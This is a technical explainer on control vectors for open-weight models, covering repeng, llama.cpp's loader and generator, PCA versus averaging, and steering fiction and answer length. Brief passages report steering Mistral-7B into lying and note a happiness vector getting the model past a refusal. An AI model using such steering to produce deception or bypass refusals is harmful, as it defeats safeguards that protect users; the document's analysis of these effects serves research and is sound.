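# Control vectors in llama.cpp: steering local language models through their activations

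## Theia Vogel's repeng and the idea of a control vector

A control vector is a set of numbers that a user adds to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to shift its tone, opinions or behavior. The model's weights (the parameters it learned in training) don't change, and the prompt needs no extra instructions. The method requires access to the model's internal state, so it suits open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many people run such models on their own machines with llama.cpp, an open-source program that Georgi Gerganov started. It has been able to load control vectors since March 2024. About two months earlier, Theia Vogel had released *repeng* (2024), a small Python library that produces a control vector in roughly a minute.

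### The hidden state

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result back to the list. This running list is called the hidden state. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, it has 1,600 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which it uses to choose the next token.

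Steering puts one extra step into this loop. Write h for the hidden state at some layer, v for the control vector's entry for that layer (a control vector is really a list of vectors, one per layer) and α for the scale, the number that sets how hard to push and in which direction:

h′ = h + αv

Adding αv to the hidden state h changes what the later layers compute. Much of their work starts with a dot product, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and sums the results. If w is the list of weights, steering changes the result from w·h to w·h + α(w·v). Every calculation whose weights line up with v therefore gets a constant push, while those with weights at right angles to v get no direct push. The final token scores also come from dot products, after a rescaling step, so tokens that line up with v become more likely. This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a model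 has a direction for "happy" or "honest", but two groups produced evidence for such directions in 2023.

### From one pair of prompts to a library

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered GPT-2-XL with a single pair of prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through the model, recorded the hidden states at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" states from the "Love" states. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the hidden state of a new prompt at the same layer. Without the vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

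When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it. The effect increased up to layer 6 and then declined. In their tests on toxic prompts with OPT, an open-weight model from Meta, steering lowered average toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised the disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8.

A few months after the GPT-2-XL work, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the wider research programme in *Representation Engineering*. They wanted both to read concepts such as honesty from a model's activations (its internal values during a run) and to control them. Instead of one pair of prompts, they used a set, typically 5 to 128, and extracted a direction with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data points vary most. Their simplest method of control was to add or subtract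 that direction. They were lukewarm about it because a fixed vector pushes the same way whatever the input. In their experiments, they got stronger control by running each new input under both contrasting prompts and adding the difference for that input, which takes extra computation every time.

Vogel chose the fixed vector, which may be less precise but which a user can compute once, save and share as a file. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the repeng repository to 21 January 2024, and part of its code derives from Zou and colleagues' code. Vogel's accompanying post, *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, cheerfully complained that the researchers had stuck mostly to safety, and tried vectors for "lazy", "left-wing" and "high on psychedelic drugs". The developer Simon Willison recommended the post on 18 February in *Representation Engineering*. A year later, the research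 literature had grown enough for Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) to write its first comprehensive survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*.

### The recipe

Vogel's worked example is an honesty vector for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small open-weight chat model. Vogel builds it from contrastive pairs of prompts that differ only in the trait. One prompt tells the model "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "untruthful". The beginning of a factual sentence follows each instruction, as if the model had already started to answer. The script cuts about 300 such sentences at many different points, always dropping at least the last five tokens, so the first few pairs end in "The", "The Earth" and so on. Both prompts in a pair have the same ending, so whatever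 it contributes to the hidden state should largely cancel when one state is subtracted from the other. The variety across pairs keeps any one sentence from dominating the vector.

Wording the prompts takes some care. For the psychedelic vector, Vogel paired "high on psychedelic drugs" with the awkward "sober from psychedelic drugs", because "sober" alone would have made the direction partly about alcohol.

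The library then runs every prompt through the model and keeps each layer's hidden state at the last token, where the model is about to predict how an honest or untruthful speaker would continue. For each pair of prompts, it subtracts the negative hidden state from the positive one. PCA reduces the differences at each layer to a single direction, and these directions together make up the control vector. Although this process is called "training", it doesn't change the model's weights. On Vogel's machine, running the prompts took 48 seconds and the PCA took 20.

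The user picks a scale for the vector and generates text as usual. Vogel's script fits directions for 31 layers but adds them at only 13, from the fifth-last to the seventeenth-last. It adds them at every token, whereas Turner and colleagues changed only some positions in the prompt.

### Averages, principal components and a missing sign

Why use PCA at all, when one could average the differences? Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did just that. The choice can matter a good deal, as a toy case shows. Suppose that the hidden state has only two entries, that the trait lies along the first, and that three pairs give the differences

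(1.0, 0.2), (0.8, −0.1), (1.2, 0.2).

The average of the three differences is (1.0, 0.1), which lies about 6 degrees off the first axis. For PCA in two dimensions, the angle θ of the main direction satisfies tan 2θ = 2Sxy / (Sxx − Syy), where Sxx and Syy are the sums of the squared entries and Sxy is the sum of their products. For the raw differences, these sums are 3.08, 0.09 and 0.36, so θ is about 7 degrees, close to the average. Standard PCA, however, first centres the data by subtracting the mean from every point. That leaves (0, 0.1), (−0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.1). The sums are then 0.08, 0.06 and 0.06, and θ is about 40 degrees. Centring removed what the three differences had in common, which was the trait, so PCA found the main direction of the remaining variation.

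repeng's default does centre. According to the changelog, which Safety CLI's *Repeng* reproduces, the library has offered three options since version 0.3.1: the default "pca_diff", a "more accurate" alternative called "pca_center", and an experimental one called "umap". A user who inspected the code, bamdad, in *Two bugs in repeng*, found that pca_diff applies ordinary PCA to positive minus negative, mean subtraction included. That is the 40-degree case.

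The name pca_center appears to refer to a different kind of centring. *EasySteer* (2025), a later steering framework, has a "Center PCA" that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its hidden states. If the difference is d, the pair becomes +d/2 and −d/2. These points already average to zero, so PCA has no mean left to remove, and the toy example again gives 7 degrees. For traits like honesty, Zou and colleagues had avoided the problem by flipping the sign of every other difference before running PCA, which brought the mean close to zero. Flipping the middle difference in the toy example gives about 3 degrees.

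The default can still work, and Vogel's results suggest that it often does, but the trait has to vary more from pair to pair than anything else does. If the three differences had been (1.0, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1) and (1.2, 0.1), centring would have left variation only along the first axis, and PCA would have found that axis exactly. Real endings may well behave a little like this, with some drawing out the contrast between an honest and an untruthful speaker much more than others.

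The default method fails outright when the positive prompt never changes. bamdad held the positive prompt fixed at "Tell me about oceans." and varied the negative one across unrelated words. The resulting vector matched the main direction of variation among the negative prompts alone, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 at every layer, so it had almost nothing to do with oceans. bamdad limited this finding to constant positives, which Vogel's recipe does not use. A second complaint, which applies more widely, is that the default method uses a randomised calculation with no fixed seed, so identical inputs can give different vectors. The variation is too small to notice for strong concepts, but bamdad measured cosine similarities between runs as low as 0.52 for weak ones.

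Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue for the average on theoretical grounds. They look for the single vector v that, when added to each negative hidden state, brings it as close as possible to its positive partner, measured by expected squared distance, E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖². The mean difference, v = E(h₊ − h₋), minimises this distance because a mean always minimises expected squared error. The theorem only concerns distances between hidden states, and a vector can do well by that measure without changing the text in the way the user wants. But Im and Li's experiments also support the average.

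They steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model on two-option questions about seven behaviours, tuning the scale separately for each method. The average beat PCA of the differences on all seven. On refusal it reached 90% accuracy against 64%, and on self-awareness 80% against 32%. The narrowest gaps, on survival instinct and wealth-seeking, were six points. Guessing would give 50%, so on several of these behaviours PCA had found nothing useful. Their PCA is centred, so the comparison is a good reason to be cautious about repeng's default, but it is little help in judging pca_center.

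Later tools have changed accordingly. Lee's *activation_steering*, an IBM library that builds on repeng, had a fix to its PCA centring in July 2025 and a new pairwise default in August, according to its README. Another tool, saklas, switched its default to the average, citing Im and Li, according to its package page, *Activation steering and trait monitoring for HuggingFace transformers*.

PCA also leaves the sign of the direction open. In the centred toy case, (0.76, 0.65) and (−0.76, −0.65) account for exactly the same variation. An average has no such ambiguity, because positive minus negative already points from "untruthful" to "honest". PCA needs a further step to choose the sign, or a scale of 2 might make the model dishonest. *EasySteer* projects all the hidden states onto the direction and reverses it if the positive prompts score lower on average than the negative ones. Zou and colleagues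 also use the labels after running PCA. A principal component has a length of one by convention, so it doesn't show how large the original differences were, and the user has to find a workable scale by trial and error.

### What the vectors did to Mistral-7B

Vogel tested the honesty vector on a question from Zou and colleagues' paper about what to tell your boss when you are late for work after partying into the night and don't want to lose your job. The model gave these replies at different scales.

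| Scale | Reply |
|---|---|
| 3 | Collapses into "a global pandemic that has caused a global pandemic", over and over |
| 2 | Promises to be honest and explain, apologises at length, never mentions the party |
| 0 (no vector) | Apologises for a late night "due to unforeseen circumstances" |
| −0.3 | Apologises for staying out too late at "a social gathering" |
| −1.5 | Says the party was a work event that ran late because of important projects |
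| −2 | Says the sky was green, and describes a pencil as a secret weapon |

The lower half of the table shows why the method is useful. With the same prompt, changing one number turns an evasive answer into a plausible lie and then into nonsense. Vogel could reproduce the −1.5 lie by prompting the model to be untruthful, but saw no obvious way to prompt for slightly more or less dishonesty.

However, the replies don't become steadily more honest as the coefficient rises. The reply at −0.3, which should be slightly less honest than the unsteered one, mentions a social gathering, while the unsteered reply refers only to "unforeseen circumstances". The reply at 2 discusses honesty at length but admits nothing. The vector seems to add, in part, the vocabulary of honesty. The left-wing vector provides stronger evidence of this effect. Asked who it was, the steered model described itself as "a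 systemic oppression and inequality distributional wealth exploiter", which uses left-wing vocabulary but doesn't express a left-wing opinion. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, since the story about the work event is a competent lie and contains no telltale words.

Vogel raised the same question and reported an odd result. The prompt asked whether a person who asked "How can I avoid going to prison?" had honest intentions. Without the vector, the model answered that the intentions might not be entirely honest. With the honesty vector added, it answered that they were honest, and with the vector subtracted, it answered flatly that they were not. Yet the vector came from prompts that told the model itself to be honest or untruthful. Vogel left the explanation to the reader, but the direction evidently covers something closer to honesty as a topic, whoever it concerns, than to the model's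 own conduct alone.

The vector for self-awareness had a similar problem. It made the model describe itself as a system for understanding human emotions, which Vogel attributed to entanglement between the two ideas. Zou and colleagues had seen the general pattern when reading concepts from activations. A small fraction of their runs did much worse than average because the sampled prompts happened to share some superficial feature, which PCA picked up.

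The output broke down at 3 even though Vogel had switched on a repetition penalty to reduce such glitches. With the psychedelic vector, it also broke down at 2.2, trailing off into a long string of the letter "o", though at 1 it had been a readable pitch for a colourful TV show. Vogel wondered whether the mention of the pandemic came from superposition, the tendency of models to pack several unrelated concepts into overlapping directions. Scale may also contribute, because as α grows, αv makes up more of the hidden state and the actual text less, and every new token receives the same push.

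Vogel's last test was whether a control vector could help a model resist users who try to talk it out of its instructions. A car dealership had put a GPT-4 chatbot on its website, and visitors had it write Python programs for fun. Vogel gave Mistral-7B a short instruction to refuse anything unrelated to cars or the dealership, then sent the message "I like cars. What is the seventh planet? It's car related!" The unsteered model answered Saturn, which is off-topic and wrong. With a vector for a single-minded dealership assistant, the model replied that the seventh car in stock was a 2018 Ford, a "classic American muscle car".

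Vogel explains that a user can add tokens to distract from a prompt, but a control vector acts on every token, including the distracting ones. The argument is sound but limited. The steered model was told to refuse and invented a car instead, and a real dealership might have preferred Saturn to an invented car. Acting on every token also doesn't make a control vector protective in general, since a happiness vector at 1.4 got the same model past a refusal.

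Each of these examples is a single reply to one prompt at one scale. Vogel generated the honesty examples at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so a second run with the same vector would produce the same text and would not show how often the effect holds. Vogel chose which examples to show and did not run a benchmark or score the replies. The examples show that a vector made in a minute can change what Mistral-7B writes, sometimes drastically, but not how reliably it does so.

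For people running models at home, the most important addition to repeng was the ability to export a vector to GGUF, the file format llama.cpp uses for models and control vectors. With this feature, introduced in version 0.2.0, users could make a vector with the full model in Python and apply it in llama.cpp to a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. According to the *repeng* README, training did not yet work on mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral, which send each token through only part of the network.

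## How llama.cpp loads, applies and generates control vectors

People had tried steering in llama.cpp before repeng came out. In *Request*, posted in January, 9a9o (2024) asked the developers for a way to adjust a model layer by layer, so that users could discourage a behavior without mentioning it in the prompt. Azeirah, a contributor, pointed to earlier work. Discussion 1460 had proposed storing a layer's output for a prompt such as "I like dogs" and using it to steer later runs, and pull request 1472, a proposed change to the program's code, had implemented the idea. That version worked only on the CPU, so people who ran their models on a graphics card couldn't use it.

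slaren, a member of the project, offered a workaround in the same thread. llama.cpp could call a user's own function for each activation it computed, and that function could overwrite the numbers. slaren warned that this would be very slow. An efficient version would have to change the computation graph, which is the list of operations that llama.cpp draws up before it runs a model. Vogel's pull request 5970 took that route.

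### Pull request 5970

According to llama.cpp's *Commit Graph* (2024), the project merged Vogel's code on 15 March 2024, with Gerganov as co-author. Twenty days later, a bot closed 9a9o's request because it had been inactive.

llama.cpp's *llama : add support for control vectors* contains a loader for GGUF vector files, three command-line options and the addition itself. For home users the main gain was memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. With the new code, an exported vector could steer the smaller copy, and according to the repeng README it would do so "with any quant". The vector fits because quantization compresses the weights and leaves the width of the hidden state alone. Whether it works equally well depends on how closely the compressed model's hidden states follow the original's, and the README reports no test of that.

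The steering itself works as it does in repeng: when a layer has finished, llama.cpp adds that layer's direction to the hidden state of every token. If several vectors are in use, the hidden state after layer l becomes

h′ₗ = hₗ + α₁v₁,ₗ + α₂v₂,ₗ + …

for every layer inside the range that the user has chosen, and stays as it was outside it. The first layer, which llama.cpp numbers 0, never gets a direction.

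These files are small. A model with 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers needs 31 directions. Each number takes four bytes, so the directions take up 31 × 4,096 × 4 = 507,904 bytes. A 4-bit version of the model is about 7,000 times larger.

### What the loader checks

A control vector is only meaningful for the model it came from or a close relative, but llama.cpp does little to check that the two match. The 2026 loader, in llama.cpp's *common.cpp*, requires each array in the file to have a name such as "direction.12", with a layer number of at least 1. Each array must also be a plain list of 32-bit numbers, the same length as the others in the file. The code that applies the vector then compares this length with the width of the model's hidden state and rejects the vector if they differ. It does not otherwise check whether the file suits the model.

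llama.cpp's own generator also writes the model's architecture to a field in the file called model_hint and the number of directions to another, but the loader reads neither. llama.cpp checks LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights produced by fine-tuning, more strictly. The adapter code, which is in the same source file as the code that adds control vectors, rejects an adapter whose architecture differs from the model's. If an adapter's arrays don't match the model's, the error message includes "maybe wrong base model?"

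An honesty vector for Mistral-7B will therefore load without an error into Llama 3 8B, which also has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. In Llama 3 8B the vector is a more or less arbitrary direction, so its effect on the text will have little to do with honesty. Checking model_hint wouldn't catch this mistake, because llama.cpp uses the architecture name "llama" for both models. Users have to keep track of which file belongs to which model.

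A failure to load the control vector has also become easier to miss. In the 2024 code, llama.cpp discarded the model and returned nothing if the vector didn't load. The 2026 setup function logs an error but leaves the model in memory, so a program that only checks whether the model loaded can run it unsteered.

### Scales and layer ranges

Users control this with three options. Their syntax has changed since 2024, as the manual page for llama.cpp's *llama-server* shows, so commands in older guides may need updating.

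| Option | In 2024 | By August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| `--control-vector` | One file, at a scale of 1 | One or more files, separated by commas |
| `--control-vector-scaled` | A file, then a scale | `FILE:SCALE`, with commas between pairs |
| `--control-vector-layer-range` | First and last layer, both inclusive | The same |

Without the third option, llama.cpp steers every layer from 1 upwards, whereas Vogel's script for Mistral-7B steers only 13 layers, numbered 15 to 27 in llama.cpp. Someone who exports a vector from repeng and keeps the same scale, but doesn't set the range, will steer each token at 31 layers instead of 13. The combined effect may well be strong enough to make the output incoherent, and the user may wrongly blame the file. Setting the range to 15 and 27 steers the same layers as Vogel's script.

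According to the README for llama.cpp's *cvector-generator*, vectors work better on layers above 10. Its example uses a scale of 0.8 on layers 10 to 31. The README includes no measurements, and the threshold probably doesn't apply to models of other sizes, since layer 10 is almost a third of the way through a 32-layer model but only an eighth of the way through an 80-layer one. Still, Vogel's range also leaves out the early layers.

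Combining vectors is plain arithmetic. Suppose that the hidden state has only three numbers, and that at some layer a "happy" vector is (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and a "formal" vector is (0.5, 0.3, 0). The user wants happier and less formal text, and picks scales of 0.8 and −0.5. The loader multiplies and adds:

0.8 × (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) = (0.16, −0.08, 0.32)

−0.5 × (0.5, 0.3, 0) = (−0.25, −0.15, 0)

Sum = (−0.09, −0.23, 0.32)

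A hidden state of (1.0, 2.0, −1.0) then becomes (0.91, 1.77, −0.68). llama.cpp sums the control vectors once, when it loads the files, so ten vectors slow the model down no more than one.

llama.cpp adds the vectors together before it applies the layer range, so they all share one range. A user can still restrict a vector to certain layers by leaving the others out of its file, because the loader treats missing layers as zeros. llama.cpp also doesn't limit the size of the sum. Two directions of length 1 add up to a length of 1.41 if they are at right angles, and 1.79 if their cosine similarity is 0.6. Someone who stacks several vectors for related traits, as people do for fiction, can therefore make the model produce gibberish even though each scale looks modest.

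Stacking was also less reliable at first. The original loader accepted two files only if their last directions belonged to the same layer. If they didn't, or if the second file was faulty, it printed a message and returned only the first vector, although according to a comment in the code it should have returned an empty result. The user jukofyork fixed this in pull request 8137, dated 27 June 2024 in llama.cpp's *Commit Graph* (2024). Since then the loader has padded the shorter vector with zeros and rejected the whole set if any file has an error. The same change let a single file hold several directions for one layer, which the loader adds together.

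### The built-in generator

At first, making a vector for llama.cpp meant running repeng in Python. On 15 June 2024 the project merged pull request 7514, by Xuan Son Nguyen with Christian Zhou-Zheng as co-author, which added a generator that works directly on GGUF models, including quantized ones. The development notes in llama.cpp's *Add cvector-generator example* show that a vector file can load and still not work properly. llama.cpp accepted one early vector as valid, but it made the model produce gibberish. The notes say a later one "clearly has the right idea, but makes the model incoherent".

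The user writes two text files with the same number of lines, one of positive prompts and one of negative prompts, and the generator pairs them line by line. It runs both prompts of each pair and records the hidden states through the kind of callback slaren had described in January. The callback is slow, but that matters much less here because each prompt runs only once.

llama.cpp's *cvector-generator.cpp* keeps the hidden state at every token, whereas repeng uses only the last token of each prompt. The generator pads the shorter prompt with spaces to make the two equally long, then subtracts the negative prompt's states from the positive prompt's, position by position.

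Take the prompts "Act extremely happy today" and "Act sad today", and treat each word as one token.

| Position | Positive | Negative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Act | Act | Near zero, so the generator drops it |
| 2 | extremely | sad | Kept |
| 3 | happy | today | Kept |
| 4 | today | (space) | Kept |

The generator drops the first row because the prompts are identical up to that point, and a hidden state depends only on the current token and the ones before it. It keeps the other three rows, but none of them pairs "happy" with "sad" because one extra word has shifted everything after it. The differences therefore mix the trait with the ordinary contrast between unrelated words. If the negative prompt were "Act extremely sad today", the generator would drop the first two rows and keep "happy" against "sad" and "today" against "today", which is much closer to what the user wants.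 Positive and negative prompts should therefore match in token count as well as meaning.

In return, the generator gets many differences from each pair of prompts. A pair that diverges early and runs to 30 tokens can supply more than 20, where repeng would get one. These differences aren't independent, since they all come from the same two prompts, so they can't replace the variety repeng gets from hundreds of different endings.

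The generator reduces the rows at each layer to one direction, using PCA by default or the mean if the user chooses it. Pull request 8069 added the mean option ten days after the tool itself was added, and its notes also include the line "fix inverted vector". At a positive scale, an inverted "happy" vector makes the model sad. The notes don't give the cause, but PCA alone doesn't determine the sign of a direction, as the toy example for repeng showed. Users can check a vector made in those ten days by trying it at a positive and a negative scale. If it is inverted, negating the scale corrects it.

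The layer numbers also seem to be off by one. The generator ignores the model's last layer, so on a 32-layer model it records layers 0 to 30. The loader rejects layer 0, so the file has to number these 31 directions 1 to 31, and each acts one layer after its source. This probably does little harm, because each layer only adds to the running hidden state and neighboring layers tend to be similar.

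### Models without the addition

llama.cpp has a separate function to build the computation graph for each model architecture, and Vogel's pull request put the addition in only one of them. Support for Command-R, a 35-billion-parameter model, had gone into llama.cpp less than two minutes earlier, with a function of its own that didn't add the vector.

On such a model, llama.cpp accepted the options, loaded the file and checked its width, then generated unsteered text without a warning. A user would naturally suspect the vector or the scale.

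Pull request 8060 addressed this in 2024. It began as a fix for Command-R, then expanded to Qwen2 and finally to all the models llama.cpp supported at the time. Its title included the words "needs testing". It also moved the addition into a shared helper, so that each graph-building function needed only a single call, though someone writing a new function could still omit it. llama.cpp gained support for the Qwen3.5 series on 10 February 2026 (llama.cpp, 2026), but those models didn't get control vectors until a later change, pull request 20653. According to the notes for release b8416, the same change added them to Qwen-Next and "the rest of the models" that lacked them.

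The problem could easily return with a new architecture. A quick test is to run the model with the control vector's scale set extremely high. A vector that reaches the hidden state will make the output incoherent at that scale, so if the text stays fluent, the model's graph is probably missing the step that adds it.

### Changing a scale while the server runs

Many people use llama.cpp through llama-server, which loads a model once and then answers requests from other programs. The server accepts control vectors only as start-up options. One user, who steered fiction with a set of sliders, had written a wrapper program that had to restart the server and reload the whole model every time a slider moved. In December 2024, in llama.cpp's *Feature Request* (2024), number 10685, the user asked for control vectors to work like LoRA adapters, whose scales the server could already change on request.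 One command would list the control vectors and another would set their scales.

A program that uses llama.cpp as a library can already change the steering by calling again the function that applies a vector, with new numbers or with none to switch steering off. A server that did this would have to account for old directions, which the function leaves in place at any layers the new vector doesn't cover. The server also saves intermediate results for tokens it has already processed, and after a change in the middle of a conversation these would still reflect the old scale unless it processed the text again.

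In May 2026 the request was still open, with two comments, a "good first issue" label and nobody assigned to it.

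## What local users have steered: fiction style and answer length

jukofyork, who repaired llama.cpp's loading of several vectors in June 2024, had a use for several at once: making local models write darker fiction. An early collection, *Creative Writing Control Vectors*, opens with "So you like happy endings? Look elsewhere!!!" Its sample command subtracts a "positive" and a "law" vector and adds a "dark" and a "chaos" one, each at a scale of 1.

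### Eight axes for fiction

By version 3.0, jukofyork offered eight axes for each model. Three concern style: simple or ornate language, explicit or descriptive storytelling, and narration or dialogue. Four pair a virtue with a vice: empathy with sociopathy, honesty with Machiavellianism, humility with narcissism, and compassion with sadism. The last runs from optimism to nihilism. The prompts for the vices mostly describe an author who writes about cruel or scheming characters rather than a cruel author. The vectors should therefore darken the story more than the model's manner toward the user, although Vogel's honesty vector blurred a similar distinction.

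To build the language axis, jukofyork's program gives the model each story idea in three versions. The baseline only assigns a role, such as "You are a novelist". The second adds that the novelist writes in clear, straightforward language, and the third instead adds that the novelist writes in rich, sophisticated language. In early notes, jukofyork called the three classes baseline, undesired and desired.

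Vogel used about 300 sentences. jukofyork combines 50 openings ("You are", "Write as" and so on), 50 roles, 10 matched descriptions and 11,835 story ideas, which makes about 296 million possible prompts for each end of an axis. jukofyork suggests a sample size equal to the width of the hidden state, because estimating how thousands of dimensions vary together takes at least one sample per dimension. For Mistral Large, which has 12,288 numbers per token, that means 36,864 prompts per axis, counting all three versions. jukofyork concedes that this may be overkill, since the method keeps only the strongest directions.

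The program then subtracts the baseline from each of the other two versions, giving a (simple) and b (ornate). Ordinary PCA on b − a favours any direction in which either one varies a lot. jukofyork instead uses the product of a and b, which picks out directions in which both move. Suppose that along one direction the simple prompts shift the model by −1 and the ornate prompts shift it by 5. The squared difference is 36 and the product is −5. Along another direction, where the shifts are 0 and 6, the squared difference is also 36, but the product is 0, so this direction drops out. The method also doesn't need to subtract the mean, which can remove the trait in repeng's default, because the baseline serves as the zero point.

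In the first of those directions, the model's ordinary style sits at 0, much closer to simple (−1) than to ornate (5). jukofyork stores the push from 0 to the midpoint, 2, in a separate "debias" vector, and the pushes from the midpoint to the two ends, −3 and +3, in the "simple" and "ornate" vectors. Debias plus ornate gives 2 + 3 = 5, the level that the ornate prompts reached, and debias plus simple gives 2 − 3 = −1. Without the debias vector, the ornate vector would stop at 3 and the simple one would overshoot to −3, so jukofyork tells users never to load either without it. Loading the simple and ornate vectors together is pointless because they cancel, leaving only the debias push.

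"Debias" here means moving the model to the middle of an axis, not removing social bias. For a chat model trained to be pleasant, the middle between optimism and nihilism is probably much bleaker than its usual fiction.

gghfez, in *gemma-3-control-vectors*, adapted the method to Google's Gemma 3 and posted a story from the 27-billion-parameter version with nihilism turned up "too high". The prompt asked for a short uplifting story about a girl walking home from work. The steered model wrote about Brenda, who leaves a shift at a diner and passes a boy stacking plastic flamingos into "a monument to suburban despair". She cheers up slightly and hurries home to watch "something equally pointless on TV". The story is coherent, and it even follows the prompt after a fashion. It is also a single sample, with no unsteered story next to it and no version from a prompt that simply asked for something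 bleak.

Vechtomova, French and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement*, built vectors for Llama 3.1 8B from contrastive pairs inspired by the films of Tarkovsky and Lynch. When they steered a single layer at moderate strength, the model's prose became more literary.

Some writing instructions don't make good vectors. In *Question from Reddit*, softwareweaver passed on a question about whether one could enforce "Do not write complex sentences or use dependent clauses". jukofyork replied that a vector can modify only one concept at a time. The maker must be able to describe that concept in five to ten ways, and its exact opposite in five to ten closely matching ways. The simple end of the language axis already steers away from complex sentences, but dependent clauses are probably too specific. jukofyork added that many other experimental vectors "didn't really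 work", so the eight published axes are the ones that remained after much trial and error.

### Several vectors at once

A user who wants ornate, bleak fiction full of dialogue has to combine vectors for three axes and lower the scale of each. If n vectors of equal length are each applied at scale s, their sum is n × s times as long as one vector when they all point the same way, and √n × s times as long when they are at right angles. To keep the total push no larger than that of one vector at full strength, s can be at most 1/n in the first case and 1/√n in the second. For four vectors, the limit is between 0.25 and 0.5, depending on how strongly they overlap. jukofyork gives the same range as a theoretical upper bound for equal scales.

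The overlap is hard for a user to guess. In *Great work!*, a message to the developer of another steering program, jukofyork wrote that some of the eight sets were much more correlated than others, despite efforts to word the prompts differently, and that combining them could be "very hit or miss". As a remedy, jukofyork proposed that the program measure the length of the hidden state, add the user's chosen vectors, and then shrink the result back to the original length.

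Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the chosen vectors add up to (5, 2). Adding them to the hidden state gives (8, 6), which has length 10. Halving this gives (4, 3), which has the original length but a different direction, so the operation acts like a rotation. jukofyork expected the rescaling to reduce the risk of gibberish from oversized hidden states and to let users think only about the ratios between vectors. It might even help with single vectors.

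If steering doubles the length of the hidden state, what later layers add counts for half as much. Rescaling to the original length fixes that, but it doesn't make large scales safe. With ten times the push, (3, 4) becomes (53, 24), and shrinking that to length 5 gives about (4.6, 2.1). That is almost exactly the direction of the control vectors, with little left of the original text.

jukofyork hadn't tried the idea in llama.cpp, whose code was "a complete nightmare to work with". The other developer added it, reported that it seemed to work fine, and had made no comparisons.

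Two useful vectors may not work as expected together, even with small scales or rotation. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes two vectors that each steered well for one task but steered for a completely unrelated task when added together. It also describes a single vector that steered for four different tasks at four different strengths. These results show that adding vectors doesn't always combine their effects, and that increasing a vector's strength doesn't always produce more of the same effect. They don't show that fiction vectors often behave this way, because Hewitt set out to learn vectors with these properties.

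### DwarfStar 4 and answer length

In May 2026, steering became available for a much stronger local model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), the creator of the Redis database, released DwarfStar 4, a program that runs the model on computers with 96 or 128 GB of memory. He wrote it in about a week with help from GPT-5.5. The program keeps some of llama.cpp's code for quantized weights but isn't a fork of it. According to its README, *DwarfStar 4* (2026), it "would not exist" without llama.cpp.

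Its steering works differently from llama.cpp's. Each layer of the model has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Where llama.cpp waits for the whole layer to finish, DwarfStar 4 edits the output of one part, usually the feed-forward part, before it joins the hidden state. If y is that output, d a direction of length 1 and s the scale, the formula in DS4's *Directional Steering* is

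y′ = y − s d (d·y)

The dot product d·y measures how much of the output y lies along d. If d = (1, 0) and y = (3, 4), then d·y = 3. With s = 1, the new output is (3, 4) − (3, 0) = (0, 4), which has no component along d. With s = −1, it is (3, 4) + (3, 0) = (6, 4), which doubles the component along d. Positive scales therefore remove a trait and negative scales strengthen it, the reverse of what a llama.cpp user would expect.

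| Output y | Projection, s = 1 | Projection, s = −1 | Constant addition of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (6, 4) | (4, 4) |
| (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (1, 4) |
| (−3, 4) | (0, 4) | (−6, 4) | (−2, 4) |

The constant addition always raises the first number by 1. The projection multiplies that number by 1 − s, so the projection has no effect where the trait is absent. In the last row, s = −1 strengthens the opposite trait. A user who amplifies "terse" with the projection is therefore relying on the model's outputs to lean toward terse already.

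The bundled example is a vector for answer length, made by averaging the differences within 100 pairs of prompts that ask for the same information briefly and in detail. When asked why databases use indexes, the model wrote 136 words without steering, 67 at a scale of −1 and 140 at a scale of 1. When asked what DNS does, it wrote 44 words without steering and 171 at a scale of 2.

The shorter answer is the clearer result, since the longer ones may have hit a limit. DS4's example commands stop the model after 160, 180 or 220 tokens. At a typical 1.3 tokens per English word, 180 tokens come to about 138 words and 220 tokens to about 169, which are close to the longest counts. The small change from 136 to 140 words could also be due to the formula, because a scale of 1 only removes the terse direction, while a scale of 2 reverses it. Two questions are too few to tell which explanation is right,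 and word counts don't measure the quality of the answers. The documentation warns that scales of −2 or −3 can make the model repeat itself.

### Could a prompt do the same?

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, thought the example made steering look unnecessary, because it is easy to ask a model to be brief. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, he points out that the tokens of a prompt also change a model's activations, and with much finer control than a vector offers. Companies that own a model can train it to behave as they want, and until recently few people had a local model strong enough to be worth steering.

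Goedecke identified two possible exceptions. One is a trait that no prompt can produce, such as intelligence. Goedecke doubts that a vector could supply it, because whatever makes a model intelligent may be spread over nearly all of its weights. The other is something that would take a very long prompt to express, such as knowledge of a particular codebase. Steering could then save room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, but Goedecke suspects that such knowledge, too, would need training.

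The way people made these two control vectors supports the argument, because a prompt had to produce each trait before they could extract it. jukofyork's ornate vector comes from prompts that ask for ornate prose, and the answer-length vector comes from prompts that ask for short answers.

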